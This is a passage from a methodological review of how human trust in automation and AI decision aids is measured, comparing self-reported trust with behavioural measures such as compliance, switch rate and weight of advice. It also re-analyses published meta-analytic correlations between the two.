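The hit rate is the share of real threats that the student reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that she reports as threats. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A low c means that she reports threats readily. The two responses are then

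compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

reliance in Meyer's sense = c after a green cue − c without cues

Suppose a student reports 50% of the threats and 16% of the harmless images without cues, which gives a c of 0.5. After a red cue she reports 84% and 50%, which gives a c of −0.5, so her compliance is 1.0. A score of zero would mean that the red cue did not change her threshold. The comparison can also reveal the opposite of compliance, when people are less likely to take a necessary action with a warning system than without one. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* classes this response as reactance.

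In this experiment, half of the students saw red cues that were right 90% of the time and green cues that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. Their compliance was the same in both cases. For the other half, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, these students did not rely on the green cues at all, even though the green cues were still right 90% of the time. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry for thresholds and response times, but not for participants' subjective estimates.

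Nobody has established why false alarms affect both responses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is error-prone. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt the simplest version of this explanation because their red and green cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss, so any sign of error makes them less willing to accept an all-clear.

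Even the effect on compliance isn't universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored collision warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

Because of this asymmetry, a study's result can depend on which behavior it measures. A study that makes a system less reliable by adding misses may find no effect on compliance but a clear effect on reliance in Meyer's sense. A meta-analysis could then average both results as effects of system reliability on trust.

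### Why agreement is a poor measure

AI systems that give advice usually have no silent state. They recommend an answer in every case, and the obvious measure is

agreement rate = decisions that match the system's answer / all decisions

People can agree with a system they have paid no attention to. Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no questions independently and are each right 80% of the time. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, so the person and the system agree in 68% of cases even though neither influences the other.

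The agreement rate also changes with the accuracy of the person or the system. If the person's accuracy rises to 90%, agreement rises to 74%. A study that treats agreement as trust could therefore find that experts trust the system more than novices do, even when neither group has looked at its advice.

The problem is worse in experiments on system reliability. If the person is still right 80% of the time but the system's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, chance agreement falls from 68% to 56%. With 20 decisions per person and only chance differences between people, this gap gives a d of about 1.1. Real participants also differ in skill, which would make d smaller. Still, a researcher could report a large effect of system reliability on behavioral trust from people who never saw a recommendation.

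Correcting for chance does not completely solve the problem. People and systems often find the same cases hard, so their errors overlap and they agree more often than the formula for independent judges predicts.

### Recording the first answer

Researchers can get around this by asking for the person's own answer before showing her the advice. Then they know when she and the system disagreed, and can calculate

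switch rate = changes to the system's answer / cases of initial disagreement

In 100 of the yes-or-no questions above, the person and the system would at first disagree on 32. If she switches to the system's answer on 8 of these, her switch rate is 25%. Her final agreement rate is 76%, which makes her seem much more willing to follow the system, because it also counts the 68 questions on which they already agreed.

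The denominator matters when readers compare studies. Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of initial disagreements in their list of formulas, but their main text describes the measure as a share of decisions. If that means all decisions, then eight switches in 100 decisions, 32 of which began with disagreement, give 8% instead of 25%.

The switch rate leaves out the 68 cases in which the two agreed from the start, although the advice may have affected those too, for example by making the person surer of her answer. It also counts every switch as an effect of the advice, but some people change their minds when they look at a question a second time. A careful study would therefore need a group that gets a second look but no advice.

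For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far the person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the operator estimates that a tank will reach its limit in 40 minutes, the system predicts 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 minutes across the 20-minute gap between her estimate and the system's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. Raees and Papangelis mistakenly print the fraction upside down, and their version gives 2 in this example.

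Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Its average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or one in which half the people ignored the advice and the other half copied it.

The main drawback of recording a first answer is that it is often unrealistic. In many workplaces, the recommendation is on the screen before the person has formed an opinion, and an alarm may sound before she can record one. Someone who has worked out and recorded an answer may also examine the advice more critically, or defend her answer because she has committed herself to it. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think harder about a case, among the few interventions that improved how people use AI advice. Asking for a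 first answer may have a similar effect and so change the behavior that researchers want to measure.

Vereschak and colleagues distinguish four procedures for presenting recommendations. The system may give its recommendation immediately, give it only on request, offer further recommendations after the first, or wait until the person has made an initial decision. Whether findings from one procedure hold in another is, they say, an open question. The procedures also allow different measures. If people have to request advice, for example, researchers can count the requests, which shows interest in the advice but not whether anyone followed it.

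### Use, takeovers and checking

Other systems, such as autopilots and pump controllers, do a job continuously. With these, researchers can record whether people leave the work to the machine and how closely they watch it.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time with automation engaged | time switched on / time available | whether the person is watching it, and how often she switches |
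| Delegation | tasks handed over / tasks she could have handed over | whether she trusts the machine or is just busy |
| Intervention | automated periods in which she takes over / all automated periods | problems that she didn't notice |
| Monitoring by gaze | time spent looking at the raw data / total time | whether she takes in what she sees |
| Requests for raw data | cases in which she asks for it / cases in which she could | checks that she would make if they took less effort |

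Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign of trust because it takes a deliberate step. The other measures of use can record passive behavior. A driver who never takes over from an automated car may trust it, may not be paying attention, or may have had an uneventful trip. Time with automation engaged is also slow to change. Kohn and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's proposal that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between modes. An operator could therefore leave the automation on for some time after starting to doubt it.

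People who monitor a machine more are depending on it less, so a meta-analyst who combines monitoring with compliance or use has to reverse the sign of the monitoring measure. Researchers can also learn things from gaze that responses do not show. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, a high rate of false alarms led pilots in simulated drone flights to look more at the gauges behind the alarm and less at their other tasks.

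Patton distinguishes glances from requests for raw data. A glance at a gauge is quick and takes almost no effort. To request data, a person has to click, read the new information and combine it with what they already know, so they may not bother even if they have doubts. Some experimenters add an artificial penalty, such as 30 seconds for every check. The number of checks then depends partly on the penalty, and participants may appear more trusting in a study with a large one.

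Response time is harder still to interpret. Researchers usually take quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust. But they may also count a slow response as trust if the automation should have handled the event, on the theory that the person had stopped watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence for this second measure as mixed. A meta-analyst therefore can't tell whether a slower response indicates more trust or less without reading how each study used the measure.

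A few researchers borrow a game from economics in which participants can send money to the machine as they would to a partner, and the money may be tripled. Vereschak and colleagues advise against using such games to measure trust because the amounts sent also reflect altruism and dislike of betrayal.

### What current studies of AI advice measure

The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty of the 22 recorded the person's answer before showing the advice, at least in some conditions. The table shows how many studies used each type of measure.

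| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice after a wrong first answer) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a right first answer against wrong advice) | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
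| Weight of advice | 1 |

Most of these measures assess whether people were right to follow the system, which is a question of calibration. Researchers still use the agreement rate, usually alongside the switch rate. Weight of advice is rare because only one of the studies asked for a numerical estimate.

These counts do not describe the whole field. Raees and Papangelis looked for studies of appropriate reliance and excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. In an older survey, Vereschak and colleagues selected papers on trust. Of the 25 papers with behavioral measures in that survey, only 3 used a switch rate and 4 took account of whether the advice was right. Researchers may have become more careful between the two reviews, but the reviews selected papers too differently for the counts to establish this.

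Even the recent experiments cover a narrow range of situations. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, one of them correct, so a participant could only accept or reject the advice. Text from a language model rarely fits this pattern. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report, keeps the outline and rewrites half of the paragraphs has neither agreed with the system nor switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such cases.

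## How strongly self-reported trust and behavior correlate

Only experiments that record both trust ratings and behavior for the same people can show whether one measure can substitute for the other. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed such experiments in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and called the average correlation across people "quite low". In an earlier version of the review, the first chapter of Patton's 2023 dissertation, which describes the method and lists the data, the average is 0.15.

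Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for peer-reviewed papers. A paper qualified if it measured trust with any questionnaire, at any point in the study, and also measured how often people used the automation or agreed with it. Patton left out papers that reported only how accurate people were, since accuracy doesn't show whether they followed the automation, and averaged correlations between trust and monitoring separately.

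This produced 25 correlations from ten papers published between 1992 and 2022. They range from −0.23 to 0.71. The chapter's results section gives a weighted average of 0.15 and its discussion gives 0.13, but the listed correlations fit 0.15 better. Patton had expected a moderate correlation.

One way to picture a correlation of this size is to pick two operators at random and ask whether the one who trusts the alarm more also acts on it more often. If trust and behavior both follow bell curves, the answer is yes in this share of pairs:

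share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.15, a researcher who used trust ratings to guess which of two operators relies more on the alarm would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

### Recounting the 25 correlations

The plain average of the 25 correlations is 0.145, and weighting them by the listed sample sizes gives 0.165, so the arithmetic behind 0.15 is sound. But the 25 rows of the table are not independent results. Five come from one paper by Chien and colleagues. Two of these list 360 people each and the other three list 120 each, which also adds up to 360, so all five may describe the same people. Together they account for half of the total weight in the weighted average. Six more rows come from a paper by Huegli and colleagues that seems to have had only two groups of participants.

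Different ways of handling this give noticeably different averages:

| How the correlations are averaged | Mean r |
|---|---|
| Every row counts equally | 0.145 |
| Rows weighted by listed sample size | 0.165 |
| Rows weighted by sample size, without Chien and colleagues | 0.10 |
| One average per paper, and every paper counts equally | 0.23 |
| One average per paper, weighted by the paper's largest sample | 0.22 |

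Counting each paper once raises the average because the papers with many rows include some of the weakest results. The six correlations from Huegli and colleagues average 0.02, and the three from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment are all negative. Three papers with one row each have correlations of 0.45 to 0.47. Averaging by paper avoids counting the same people several times, so 0.22 or 0.23 is probably a better summary of these data than 0.15. The estimate is still imprecise because there are only ten papers, and a rough 95% interval around 0.23 runs from 0.07 to 0.38.

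At least one result is missing from the table. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance in Meyer's sense, but for compliance they said only that the correlation was not significant. With 80 participants, it must have been between −0.22 and 0.22. Entering it as zero lowers the plain average from 0.145 to 0.14 and the average by paper from 0.23 to 0.21, so this omission matters little. It would matter more if other researchers had also left out weak correlations. Patton had to drop many papers because they did not report the necessary statistics, and their correlations are unknown.

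Part of the range from −0.23 to 0.71 is noise. The 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with only six participants, and a correlation of that size across six people has a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.97. But chance can't explain all of the spread. Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance in 72 people (interval 0.24 to 0.62), while one of the correlations from Huegli and colleagues, also for compliance, was −0.22 in 98 people (interval −0.40 to −0.02). These results are too far apart to be estimates of the same number, so the strength of the link must depend on the task, the machine, the questionnaire or the people. An average doesn't show this variation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also describes the correlation as generally positive but widely varying in strength.

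The type of behavior may be one source of the variation. Sorting the 25 rows by Patton's labels gives these averages:

| Behavior | Rows | Mean r | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance in Meyer's sense | 9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Compliance | 10 | 0.13 | 4 |
| Use of the automation | 6 | 0.07 | 4 |

Three of the papers, by Davenport and Bustamante, Huegli and colleagues, and Wiczorek and Meyer, tested both compliance and reliance in Meyer's sense on the same people. In all three, trust was more closely related to reliance than to compliance. An operator who trusts her alarm would then be somewhat more likely to stay at her desk while it is silent, but not noticeably more likely to get up when it sounds. Three papers are too few to establish this, and the averages for the other rows compare different experiments, but the results suggest that a study of compliance alone could miss a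 real link between trust and behavior.

### Trust and monitoring

For monitoring, Patton found an average correlation of −0.14 across four correlations from three papers, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to check it less. One of the four correlations was positive (r = 0.35). It came from a study by Pak and colleagues, who let participants open additional information before accepting or rejecting the machine's suggestion. Those with higher trust did so more often. Because opening this information takes more effort than a glance, Patton repeated the calculation without this study and found an average of −0.31.

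On this basis, Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust. The argument for the exclusion is reasonable, but the remaining evidence is thin. It consists of three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six people. One of the two correlations from the group of 35 also uses a measure of dispositional trust, which is a propensity to trust machines rather than an attitude to the system being monitored.

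In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three of their own eye-tracking experiments. Participants who rated the automation's performance more highly looked at it less often. The team did not find this link for trust based on the automation's process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it to do). A trust score that combined all three kinds of item would therefore correlate more weakly with monitoring than a score based only on performance items.

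### A second estimate, from studies of AI

Yu's 2025 thesis contains a larger meta-analysis, of 104 articles about trust in AI. It is mainly about what raises and lowers trust, but some of the studies measured trust in more than one way, and Yu used these to estimate how closely beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior are related. The last column shows the result of the formula for pairs of people given above.

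| Measures | Mean correlation | 95% interval | Middle 80% of true correlations | Pairs in which the person higher on one measure is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the system's ability, and attitude | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.85 | 75% |
| Attitude and intention | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 | −0.19 to 0.98 | 63% |
| Attitude and behavior | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 | −0.09 to 0.61 | 58% |

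Self-reported trust correlates more weakly with measures that are closer to action. Even attitude and intention, which are both self-reported, correlate only moderately on average, and the correlation varies so much that the average is a poor predictor of any one study's result. Trust scores and intentions correlated much more strongly in the online experiments by McGrath and colleagues. Yu warns that some scales mix beliefs with intentions, which would inflate the correlation.

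Yu's 0.26 for attitude and behavior is higher than Patton's 0.15. A possible reason is that Yu corrected for measurement error, which tends to weaken correlations. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measurement reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behavior measure)

For the correction, Yu set the reliability of attitude questionnaires to each study's reported alpha, or to 0.88 if the study reported none, and the reliability of behavioral measures to 1.00. With an alpha of 0.88, an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.24 / √0.88 = 0.26, an increase of only about 0.02. The same correction would raise Patton's 0.15 to 0.16.

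Setting the measurement reliability of behavior at 1.00 assumes that a count of followed recommendations contains no random error. That is unlikely, because a person who follows 12 of 20 recommendations today might follow 15 tomorrow for no particular reason. If the true reliability were 0.6, correcting for it would raise Patton's correlation to 0.21 and Yu's to 0.34. The underlying link between trust and behavior may therefore be stronger than either average. This correction is more useful to theorists than to researchers who want to substitute one measure for the other, because the measures those researchers have include the error.

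How the results are counted explains more of the difference than the correction does. Averaged by paper, Patton's data give 0.23, which Yu's correction would raise to 0.24, close to 0.26. The reviews also differ in that Patton used only correlations reported in the papers, whereas Yu converted other results, such as regression coefficients and tests of group differences, into correlations. Regression coefficients often adjust for other variables, so a converted value can be higher or lower than the plain correlation.

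The reviews also cover separate literatures, and none of Patton's ten papers is among Yu's 104. Patton searched mainly human factors research, and the oldest experiments in the table had people run simulated industrial plants in the early 1990s. Yu searched seven databases for studies of AI published up to April 2023, just before research on chatbots such as ChatGPT took off. People may well act on their trust more, or less, when a system gives advice than when it sounds an alarm, but these averages can't show whether they do. Yu's interval of 0.04 to 0.48 easily includes 0.15, so there may be no real difference between the averages. The interval's width suggests that only about ten studies contributed to Yu's estimate.

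### Army pilots

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between self-reported trust and reliance on automation among 17 US Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the pilots handled four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring a system, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. After each trial they rated their trust on the Jian checklist.

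Checklist scores did not predict how long pilots left the automation on (p > 0.48), whether they handed over a task on their own initiative (p = 0.99), or whether they followed a prompt (p = 0.39). The p-value is the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Propensity to trust machines predicted checklist scores but not behavior. Pilots were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a high workload.

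Ranes and colleagues describe this as a gap between belief and behavior, but with 17 pilots they were likely to detect only a strong link. A simple correlation across 17 pilots has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.26, as in Yu's average, a study of this size would detect it about 17% of the time, and if it were 0.15, about 9% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly 115 people in the first case and 350 in the second. The team's statistical models used all four trials from each pilot, which improves the estimates for each pilot but doesn't increase the number of pilots. The result rules out a very close link between trust and use in this task, but it is as consistent with a weak or moderate link as with no link.

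In the same experiment, the automation was right 70% of the time in two trials and 90% of the time in the other two. Pilots used it about equally at both levels of reliability, even though reliability should matter most for trust. This finding is harder to attribute to the questionnaire. Perhaps five minutes was too short for pilots to notice the difference, or they were too busy to adjust.

### Trust measured just before each decision

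In recent work, trust and behavior agree most strongly in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), a study of AI advice. Participants each worked through 30 problems in a row. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. The study used this rating as their trust at the start of the next problem.

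The first experiment had three versions. In two of them, each with 30 people, participants answered school science questions with an AI whose stated confidence was either accurate or too high. In the third, 20 medical doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the cases of initial disagreement by trust rating and calculated the switch rate at each level. The correlation between trust level and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95.

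These figures describe groups of decisions, so they can't be compared with 0.15 or 0.26. Suppose people at trust level 0 switch to the AI's answer in 20% of disagreements, people at level 1 in 24%, and so on up to 60% at level 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The eleven switch rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But at each level, some decisions end in a switch and others don't. Grouping removes this variation. Across the individual decisions in the example, the correlation between trust and switching is only 0.26.

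The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. If the decisions had been split evenly between the two levels of trust in each comparison, these differences would correspond to correlations of about 0.24 and 0.28. Accepting wrong diagnoses three times as often could harm many patients, even though trust leaves most of the variation in the doctors' decisions unexplained.

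The analysis also pooled decisions from all participants, so the pattern may come partly from generally trusting people being more willing to switch, and partly from changes within each person over the 30 problems. Participants saw the correct answer each time, so a run of good advice could also have raised both their next rating and their willingness to switch, without one causing the other.

Srinivasan and Thomason later tested several ways of estimating people's trust from records of their interactions alone, including models trained for the purpose. None could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. So even in a study where trust and switching seem closely linked, behavior was a poor substitute for self-reported trust.

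### Agreeing with an AI and checking its reasoning

A correlation can also be high because the measure of behavior actually records another opinion. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which an AI model writes out its reasoning step by step. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the scenario was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

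Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error.

Park and colleagues treat agreement as a behavioral measure, but participants had no decision to make and only rated their agreement on a scale. The 0.82 is therefore a correlation between two self-reports given one after the other. The trust question is also close to a trust intention. Looking for an error is more like something people do with a system, and it correlates less strongly with trust, sharing about 20% of its variance. Even this correlation may be inflated, since participants again gave the two answers close together.

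People's trust depended on whether they noticed the errors. When the reasoning was flawed, those who reported the flaw gave an average trust rating of 2.0, and those who missed it gave 3.1, almost the same as the 3.2 for sound explanations. The tone of the explanation affected error reporting but not trust. When the model's reasoning used confident words such as "definitely", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording. Average trust was 2.70 in both groups, so the trust ratings alone would not have shown that tone had any effect.

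Self-reported reliance differs from both attitudes and observed actions. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their trust in a model and their reliance on it. When they switched to the model's answer, their trust ratings were 5.5% higher than in other trials, but their reliance ratings were 33% higher. In 29% of the trials where they and the model had agreed, they rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, which confirms that agreement often reflects people's own judgment. Verí describes a longer questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI. Such ratings may capture more of what people do than a trust scale would, but people still have to remember and report it accurately.

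Some studies compare trust with how much people benefit from a machine. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Each person's trust in the system minus their self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with how much the system improved their accuracy. This is similar to the stronger correlations in Patton's table, although those are between trust alone and reliance.

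### When averages move together or apart

The question so far has been whether people who score high on one measure also score high on the other. Many experiments instead test whether a change to the machine moves average trust and average behavior in the same direction.

A change in design can increase reliance on an AI aid without a detectable increase in self-reported trust. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, which compared four designs that presented the aid's estimates with more or less detail and uncertainty. In daily surveys, the two designs with the lowest average trust (3.08 and 2.77) had reliance rates of about 0.59, nearly double the baseline design's 0.32, although trust in the baseline was slightly higher (3.16). The differences in reliance from the baseline were significant, while the differences in trust between the designs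 were not.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) also found different patterns in self-reported and behavioral trust. The researchers recorded behavior during each driving scenario but asked about trust only afterward, so trust may have changed in between. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Yin and colleagues, in which both kinds of measure showed a similar pattern.

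Average trust and average dependence agree best when researchers vary system reliability. In the studies Patton reviewed for the dissertation, both consistently rose when the automation was right more often, but the papers reported too few figures for Patton to say by how much. In their 2024 article, however, Patton and Wickens concluded that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence.

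For example, suppose a factory replaces a pressure alarm with a better one. The operators' average trust rises from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and the share of alarms they act on rises from 60% to 70%. A manager who assumed that behavior would change as much as the ratings would have predicted 80%. The exact ratio between the two changes depends on how researchers put ratings and actions on a common scale, and it may not hold for other changes to a machine, such as adding explanations.

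This joint rise doesn't imply that trust and behavior are correlated among the operators. Every operator's rating could go up by 20 points and every operator's response rate by 10 percentage points, and the most trusting operators would still be no more likely than the others to act on an alarm. Similarly, Patton says that if better automation changes one measure, researchers may assume that the other has moved in the same direction, but they can't work out its level. There is reason for caution even about the direction, since the Army pilots' use of the automation stayed the same when it became more reliable.

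The joint rise can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose half of the participants in an experiment get a good alarm and half get a poor one, and that trust and behavior are unrelated within each group. If the better alarm raises trust by one standard deviation and behavior by half of one, the correlation over all participants will be r = 0.11, not far below Patton's average. Some of the published correlations between trust and behavior may therefore partly reflect differences in the quality of the machines participants used. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately within each group.

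## Why self-reports and behavior come apart

Researchers who measure trust by what people do can blame these weak correlations on the ratings. Their own case rests on a short argument:

1. People who trust an aid use it, and people who distrust it do not.
2. Nothing else has much effect on whether they use it.
3. Therefore, how much people use an aid shows how much they trust it.

The first premise has some support. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, preferring to do the work by hand. They describe the correlation between trust and use as high, although both correlations that Patton lists from their research come from six people, and one is negative.

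Even if the first premise is true, the argument still depends on the second, which is much weaker. Everyone who trusts an alarm might act on it, but others might act on it because a manager told them to, and a researcher who counts responses could not tell the two groups apart. Kohn and colleagues call working backward from behavior to its causes the inverse problem.

### What else makes people use a machine

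Besides trust, the best-known influence on whether people rely on automation is self-confidence. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had operators run a simulated pasteurization plant, using either automatic controllers or manual control. Operators' trust in the controllers and confidence in their own manual control together predicted which they chose. Lee and Moray (1994) proposed that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

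For example, two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump controller at 6 out of 7. One rates her own skill at controlling the pump at 4, and the other rates his at 7. According to the rule, she will use the controller and he won't. A researcher who recorded only whether they used it would wrongly conclude that he trusts it less.

Patton found a similar pattern in experiments in which participants managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation. Patton also describes a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but was a poor guide to how well they could do the task.

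Workload can also change behavior. A busy operator may leave a controller on because she has no time to do anything else. But Patton reports that experiments that varied workload have had conflicting results. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people with a higher workload spent less time looking at the automated task and trusted the automation less, so a researcher who took reduced monitoring as a sign of trust would have got the direction wrong. Zhang and Yang also found less monitoring, but no change in trust or reliance. Chien and colleagues found higher trust and compliance under a high workload, but higher reliance, in Meyer's sense, under a low one.

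People may use a system they doubt because it is convenient or lets them ask questions privately. One of the eight students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* called AI terrible at math but said it was the only option at 2 AM. Another used it more than seemed wise because nobody could see the questions.

People may also rely on something because they have no other option, as a patient might when following a doctor's advice. Hoff and Bashir proposed in a 2015 review, which Patton cites, that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping. For example, if a plant required its operators to check every alarm, compliance would be 100% whatever they thought of the alarms. Because compliance would not vary, it could not correlate with trust.

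People's knowledge of AI also seems to matter. Participants in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) made a decision, discussed it with an AI system, and decided again. When the analysis controlled for their first decision, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance (standardized coefficient 0.21), and so did AI literacy (0.18). Other kinds of trust had no significant effect.

Not every study finds these other causes. Drzakowski (2005) had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with an optional automatic screener. Trust and positive feelings toward the screener affected how much they used it. Belief in their own ability and a wish to reduce mental effort had no significant effect, although a sample of this size would detect a simple correlation of 0.2 about 90% of the time. The second premise may be roughly true in some tasks, but researchers would have to show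 that it holds in theirs.

### Does trust explain why people use better machines more?

If trust determined behavior, a more accurate alarm would change what people do mainly by changing how much they trust it. Trust would then be a mediator, a variable through which accuracy affects behavior.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this with 56 people in a simulated chemical plant. Each person worked with an alarm that was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They could not check whether an alarm was right, and they had a second task to do at the same time. The researchers measured how accurate people believed the alarms to be, how much they trusted them, and how often they responded:

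| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy and response rate | 0.65 |
| Trust and response rate | 0.35 |
| Perceived accuracy and trust | 0.30 |

These figures are enough to work out how much of the first correlation runs through trust. The step from perceived accuracy to trust is 0.30. The step from trust to response rate, among people who consider the alarms equally accurate, is

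(0.35 − 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

Multiplying the two steps gives 0.05, the part of the 0.65 effect that operates through rated trust. The other 0.60 does not involve rated trust, and Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant mediation.

Trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, and higher for the alarms that were right only 10% or 30% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were mostly rating how predictable the alarm was. A person who is sure that an alarm is nearly always wrong can give it a fairly high rating for that reason and still sensibly ignore it.

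People acted on the two most accurate alarms more than 90% of the time, which fits what the paper's title suggests, that they calculated what was best for them. Their responses to the other alarms fit this less well. Participants gained 2 points for a correct response and lost 2 for a wrong one, so with an alarm that was right 30% of the time, they would have earned 0.8 points per alarm by ignoring all of them. Instead, they responded to roughly the share of alarms that they believed to be correct. Acting on a random 30% of these alarms earns only about 0.3 points per alarm.

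Trust plays a larger role in other experiments. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) had 44 people operate a flight simulator while a warning system gave signals that were right 90% or 60% of the time. Participants rated their trust halfway through, so the ratings came before the behavior they were supposed to explain. Trust accounted for part of the effect of system reliability on how often people agreed with the signals, but not for the effect on their reaction times. An earlier version of the paper mentions several studies with similar timing that found no mediation.

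In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) proposed a reason for the mixed results. They argued that trust can act as a mediator only if the operator faces an obvious choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. An alarm presents such a choice because the operator has to decide whether to respond, but nothing prompts a decision while the alarm is silent.

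They tested this with 88 people, again with a flight task and a warning system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for half of the participants and mostly misses for the other half. Half were assigned to a high-risk group and half to a low-risk group. False alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated this effect. Misses reduced reliance in Meyer's sense, but the evidence favored the view that trust did not mediate that effect.

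The participants rated their trust in the system's performance, process and purpose. When Chancey and Handley analyzed these ratings separately, trust in the system's purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but only in the high-risk group. If this result holds generally, experiments in which participants have nothing to lose will underestimate how much trust matters in a real control room. The result needs replication because each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people.

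Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on themselves when risk is high. Higher stakes could therefore make trust more important while reducing reliance on automation.

In all of these experiments, the researchers varied the machine and then measured both trust and behavior. They never changed trust directly. An operator who notices many false alarms may lower her trust rating and also stop responding to alarms, without the lower trust causing the change in behavior. A statistical test for mediation can't rule this out.

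### The case for behavior

Researchers who prefer to measure behavior can reasonably reply that people lose nothing by giving an untrue rating. An operator may rate her trust in an alarm 6 out of 7 because her manager bought it, or because she doesn't want to seem hostile to new technology. But when she stays at her desk because the alarm is silent, she risks a burst tank.

Asking people to rate their trust during a task interrupts the work, and ratings given afterward depend on memory, as Kohn and colleagues note. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* treats self-reports as too intrusive for applied settings, where behavior is easier to record.

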